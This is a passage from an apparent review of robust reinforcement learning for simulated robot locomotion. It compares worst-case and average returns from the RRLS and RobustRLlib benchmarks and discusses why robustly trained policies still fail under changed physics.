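| TD3 | −124; 2,600 | −546; 2,351 | 69; 733 | 114; 2,965 |
| Domain randomization | 20; 7,501 | 2,211; 6,170 | 245; 1,688 | 1,318; 4,611 |
| M2TD3 | 2,323; 5,577 | 2,032; 4,001 | 274; 1,193 | 2,214; 4,311 |
| RARL | 960; 4,651 | −212; 207 | 170; 276 | 360; 2,493 |
| NR-MDP | −745; 4,198 | −819; 1,389 | 6; 340 | 16; 1,501 |

Domain randomization had the highest average on every body, and M2TD3 had the highest worst case on all but HalfCheetah. This matches what each method optimizes, but the differences in worst case are often small compared with the variation between seeds. On Hopper, the worst-case score was 274 for M2TD3 (standard deviation 132) and 245 for domain randomization (standard deviation 167). RARL had a better worst case than TD3 on all four bodies but a lower average on three of them. On HalfCheetah, RARL's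 average was less than a tenth of TD3's.

For Hopper and Walker2d, the worst-case scores of M2TD3 and domain randomization are close to those that Tanabe and colleagues reported in 2022 for the same boxes. For Ant, M2TD3's worst-case score is 2,323, whereas Tanabe and colleagues reported 100. Both studies used ten seeds and 5 million steps, so a difference in software or test procedure may explain the gap. Evidently, a worst-case score from a single study can be unreliable even with ten seeds.

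### Twenty algorithms on the same sweeps

Chen and colleagues published a much larger comparison, RobustRLlib, in October 2026. Its main test covers six ordinary algorithms and 14 robust ones. Eight of the 20 learn online, by controlling the simulated body, and the other 12 learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded movements.

The test changes one factor at a time. For Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, it changes gravity, morphology (the body's shape) or actuator gear (the strength of the motors) by up to 40 percent. It doesn't vary friction for these bodies, or mass by itself. The three bodies account for 144 of the 220 settings, and the rest involve tasks such as steering a car and opening a door with a robot hand. Every task counts equally, so locomotion makes up half of an algorithm's overall score.

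On RobustRLlib's normalised scale, the robust methods scored higher than the ordinary ones at all four levels of change. Their lead was 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 points at the severest. For the walking and hopping bodies, these two levels are changes of 10 and 40 percent.

Robust methods lost 5.2 points more than ordinary ones between the mildest and the most severe level, so their higher scores at 40 percent don't show that they degrade more slowly.

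### How much of the gain comes from the robust method?

A robust method usually modifies an ordinary algorithm, which may already be better than most. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated each gain in two ways, first over the method's own base algorithm and then over the average of all six ordinary algorithms. Brackets give 95 percent intervals from resampling the training seeds:

| Type of method | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over the average ordinary algorithm | Methods in the first comparison |
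|---|---|---|---|
| online, changed learning rule or inputs | +5.5 [2.8, 8.3] | +9.5 [7.2, 11.8] | 3 |
| online, changed training environment | +6.6 [3.8, 9.6] | +9.6 [7.3, 11.8] | 2 |
| offline, changed learning rule | +3.8 [0.8, 6.4] | +2.9 [1.3, 4.4] | 1 |
| offline, changed data | −0.1 [−2.7, 2.1] | +7.6 [4.2, 11.1] | 1 |
| offline, generated futures | +2.5 [−0.3, 4.9] | +9.8 [7.9, 11.7] | 3 |

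The gain in the last row depends heavily on the choice of comparison. The three methods in that row all build on an offline algorithm called IQL and train on possible future movements generated by a learned model. They scored 9.8 points above the average ordinary algorithm but only 2.5 above IQL, and the interval for the difference from IQL includes zero. IQL itself must therefore have scored about 7.3 points above the average, which is roughly three quarters of the 9.8-point gain.

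The online methods' gains of 9.5 and 9.6 points over the average may also partly reflect differences in how the algorithms learned and which tasks they performed. Four of the six ordinary algorithms learned offline, and half of the offline tasks were different from the online ones.

Even when a method outperforms its own base algorithm, the gain can come partly from advantages other than robust training. The first row covers ATLA and ATLA-SA, which train a policy against a network that distorts its observations. Both trained for about 5 million steps, while their base algorithm, PPO, trained for 2 million. ATLA-SA also has a memory of the last 100 steps, which PPO lacks. Chen and colleagues kept the training lengths from the original ATLA study, but in their own training curves PPO still improved considerably between 1 and 2 million steps, so it might have improved further with another 3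 million.

The second row is a fairer comparison because it appears to pair methods trained for the same number of steps: a version of RARL with PPO (2 million) and domain randomization with SAC (1 million). The 6.6-point gain is therefore good evidence that changing the training environment helps on these tests.

### When training and test use the same factors

Domain-randomized SAC was trained with variation in the same three factors that the sweeps change on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d: gravity, morphology and actuator gear. Each training episode used values between 0.9 and 1.1 times nominal. The mildest test level, at 0.9 and 1.1, is on the edge of that range, and the other three levels are outside it.

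Part of this method's lead therefore comes from the match between its training and the test. That match is a legitimate advantage if an engineer knows which properties of a robot are uncertain, but the lead doesn't show how the policy would cope with a property that wasn't varied in training, such as friction.

Chen and colleagues also ran a more varied set of tests on Hopper, in which domain-randomized SAC was the best online method under changed dynamics. But three of the five dynamics tests changed actuator gear, either for the whole episode or gradually within it. The other two pushed the torso and added random disturbances to the body's motion.

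The same method came first when commands or observations arrived late, although it hadn't trained with delays. ATLA-SA, which trains against distorted observations, did best with both distorted observations and disturbed actions. Robustness can therefore carry over to disturbances that a method wasn't designed for. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's intended target doesn't reliably predict where it will do best.

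### Hopper with six changes at once

RobustRLlib also includes a joint test of Hopper, with factors adapted from OmniH2O, a control system for humanoid robots. All of these changes apply in the same episode:

| Change | Range or size |
|---|---|
| friction of the foot and other body parts | 0.38 to 1.06 times nominal |
| mass of the body parts | 0.81 to 1.17 times nominal |
| actuator gear | 0.84 to 1.14 times nominal |
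| push on the torso | 119 newtons for 0.08 seconds, every 5 seconds |
| random noise in the motor commands | standard deviation of 0.06 |
| delay before a command takes effect | 8 or 16 milliseconds |

Chen and colleagues ran the test on their strongest robust methods, ATLA-SA (online) and RORL (offline). Both fell below half of their nominal scores, and changing several parameters together lowered scores more than changing any one of them alone.

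This is clear evidence of brittleness, since the changes in mass and motor strength are modest and the delay is at most two control steps. But it doesn't show that changes in physical parameters make each other's effects worse. The test also includes pushes, noise and delay, and Chen and colleagues group pushes with friction, mass and actuator gear as "dynamics", so a fall could be due to the push alone.

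The separate results also make it hard to detect an interaction. Delay alone reduced the Hopper score by about two thirds, and the dynamics group reduced it even more. Subtracting both losses from a nominal score of 100 predicts a joint score below −33, but a Hopper that falls immediately still scores around zero. The joint score would therefore almost certainly be higher than the additive prediction, even if the two groups of changes made each other's effects worse.

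To isolate the effect of the physical parameters, a tester could remove the pushes, noise and delay, then change friction, mass and actuator gear one at a time and then together, using the same values. Including domain-randomized SAC would also be useful. ATLA-SA and RORL both target observation errors, so their failure in this test doesn't show how a policy trained on varied physics would perform.

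### Why do robustly trained policies still fail?

One possible reason is that training covers too narrow a range. Domain-randomized SAC was trained on changes of up to 10 percent and then tested on changes of 40 percent. The ordinary Hopper policies of 2016 are an extreme case, each trained at a single torso mass. EPOpt largely solved that problem by training on a wider range of masses. In 2026, Kim and Sreenath found that policies trained with domain randomization lost more return outside their training range than inside it.

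But training on a wider range isn't always enough. In RRLS, domain randomization and M2TD3 trained on the whole box, yet their worst returns on Hopper were only 245 and 274. Standing still earns far more, so these policies must have fallen early. Perhaps no policy could hop at the most extreme settings in that box. That explanation is less convincing for Packer and colleagues' Hopper. There, PPO succeeded in only 40 percent of episodes inside its training box, but EPOpt reached 81 percent with the same base algorithm.

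**Training against the wrong disturbance.** NR-MDP in RRLS is the clearest example of this problem. The table compares its return against its own adversary with its results under changed physics:

| Body | Against its own adversary | Average under changed physics | Worst under changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,140 | 340 | 6 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,990 | 1,389 | −819 |
| Walker2d | 5,170 | 1,501 | 16 |
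| Ant | 5,580 | 4,198 | −745 |

The policies had learned to handle interference with their motor commands, but this helped little when the body or floor changed. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that an adversary that interferes with motor commands can't reproduce every change in mass or friction. In their own tests, however, training against three such adversaries still raised Hopper's return across changes in mass and friction.

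Rajeswaran and colleagues tested how a policy handles changes in a parameter they had kept fixed in training. They trained an EPOpt policy with varying friction, damping and joint inertia but a fixed torso mass of 6. The policy handled a broad range of torso masses, though not as broad as when mass also varied in training. Varying some parameters in training can therefore partly make up for not varying another.

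A robust method's results depend partly on the algorithm it is built on. EPOpt failed completely with A2C, which shows that a robust method can prevent an algorithm from learning at all. A2C by itself succeeded in only 15 percent of Hopper episodes at default physics, so its 11 percent in the box mainly reflects poor hopping rather than sensitivity to changed physics. In RobustRLlib, algorithms that reuse old experience, such as SAC, generally did better on the locomotion tasks than those that learn only from recent attempts, such as PPO. A robust method built on PPO may therefore score lower than one built on SAC even if it adds more robustness.

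A strong base algorithm isn't enough either, since all the methods in RRLS were versions of TD3 and some still had worst-case scores near or below zero. To separate the two problems, testers need each method's nominal score and its gain over a base algorithm trained for the same number of steps.

The best gait for a heavy body on a rough floor may work poorly for a light body on a slippery floor. A fixed policy that reacts only to the current observation can't always distinguish these situations, so it may use a compromise gait for both.

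The static-model method of Zouitine and colleagues offers some support for this explanation. It keeps a list of specialist policies, each trained at one difficult setting. At every step, it follows the most pessimistic specialist among those whose learned models predicted the last movement well. If no model fits, it uses a policy trained with domain randomization. Checking the last movement gives the method a little information about the current physics that an ordinary reactive policy doesn't have.

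The table shows its worst-case scores with a grid search for the difficult settings. Ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1:

| Body | Two uncertain parameters | Three uncertain parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 6.52 | 4.94 |
| Walker2d | 1.34 | 2.33 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.13 | 0.61 |
| Ant | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The large improvement on Hopper shows that a better worst case than M2TD3's was physically possible there. It doesn't prove that a single policy couldn't do as well, because the specialists also used a different base algorithm, SAC. The poor results on Ant show that switching between specialists doesn't always help.

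Zouitine and colleagues also checked whether a policy could handle a bad setting at all, in a task where a humanoid stands up from the floor. The starting policy scored 56,700 at its worst setting. Policies trained specifically at that setting scored between 69,900 and 158,100 there, depending on the seed, so a better solution existed that the starting policy had not found.

Another way to overcome the limits of a fixed policy is to adapt it to the target robot. Rajeswaran and colleagues started EPOpt with a badly wrong estimate of Hopper's mass and friction. After each episode on the target robot, the method updated the estimate and retrained the policy in simulation. After five episodes, the policy's return was above 2,500, which roughly means it hopped to the end without falling. Ordinary training from scratch needed more than 20,000 episodes to match the final policy.

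A policy with memory could in principle adapt to changed physics without retraining. Packer and colleagues tested this with RL², which feeds past actions and rewards into a recurrent network. It almost never succeeded on Hopper, even at default physics, so the experiment couldn't show whether memory helps when the physics changes. ATLA-SA, the strongest online method in RobustRLlib, also has memory, but those results don't show how much the memory contributed.

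The evidence doesn't show which of the four explanations is correct, and more than one can apply to the same policy. If a specialist succeeds at a setting where a robust policy fails, the tester can retrain the robust policy with that setting added to its training range. If the retrained policy succeeds, the original range was too narrow. If it still fails, the tester can give it a memory or the true parameter values to find out whether it lacked information about the physics.

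### The average gains are real

Robust training can still help, despite these failures. In RobustRLlib, both types of online method improved even on their own base algorithms, with intervals that exclude zero. Training length may explain part of one gain, but not the 6.6 points from changing the training environment. In RRLS, domain randomization more than doubled TD3's average return on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper and raised it by 56 percent on Walker2d. M2TD3 also beat TD3's average on all four bodies.

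Such gains matter to someone whose robots differ from the simulator in many small ways and who can tolerate an occasional fall. The averages in RRLS weight every setting in the box equally, including very unlikely bodies, so the gain on a realistic mix of robots could be larger or smaller. The mildest level of the RobustRLlib sweeps is closer to everyday errors, and the robust methods had their largest lead at that level.

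A higher average return is weaker evidence of safety. In RRLS, domain randomization raised the average return on Hopper from 733 to 1,688, but the worst return was still only 245.
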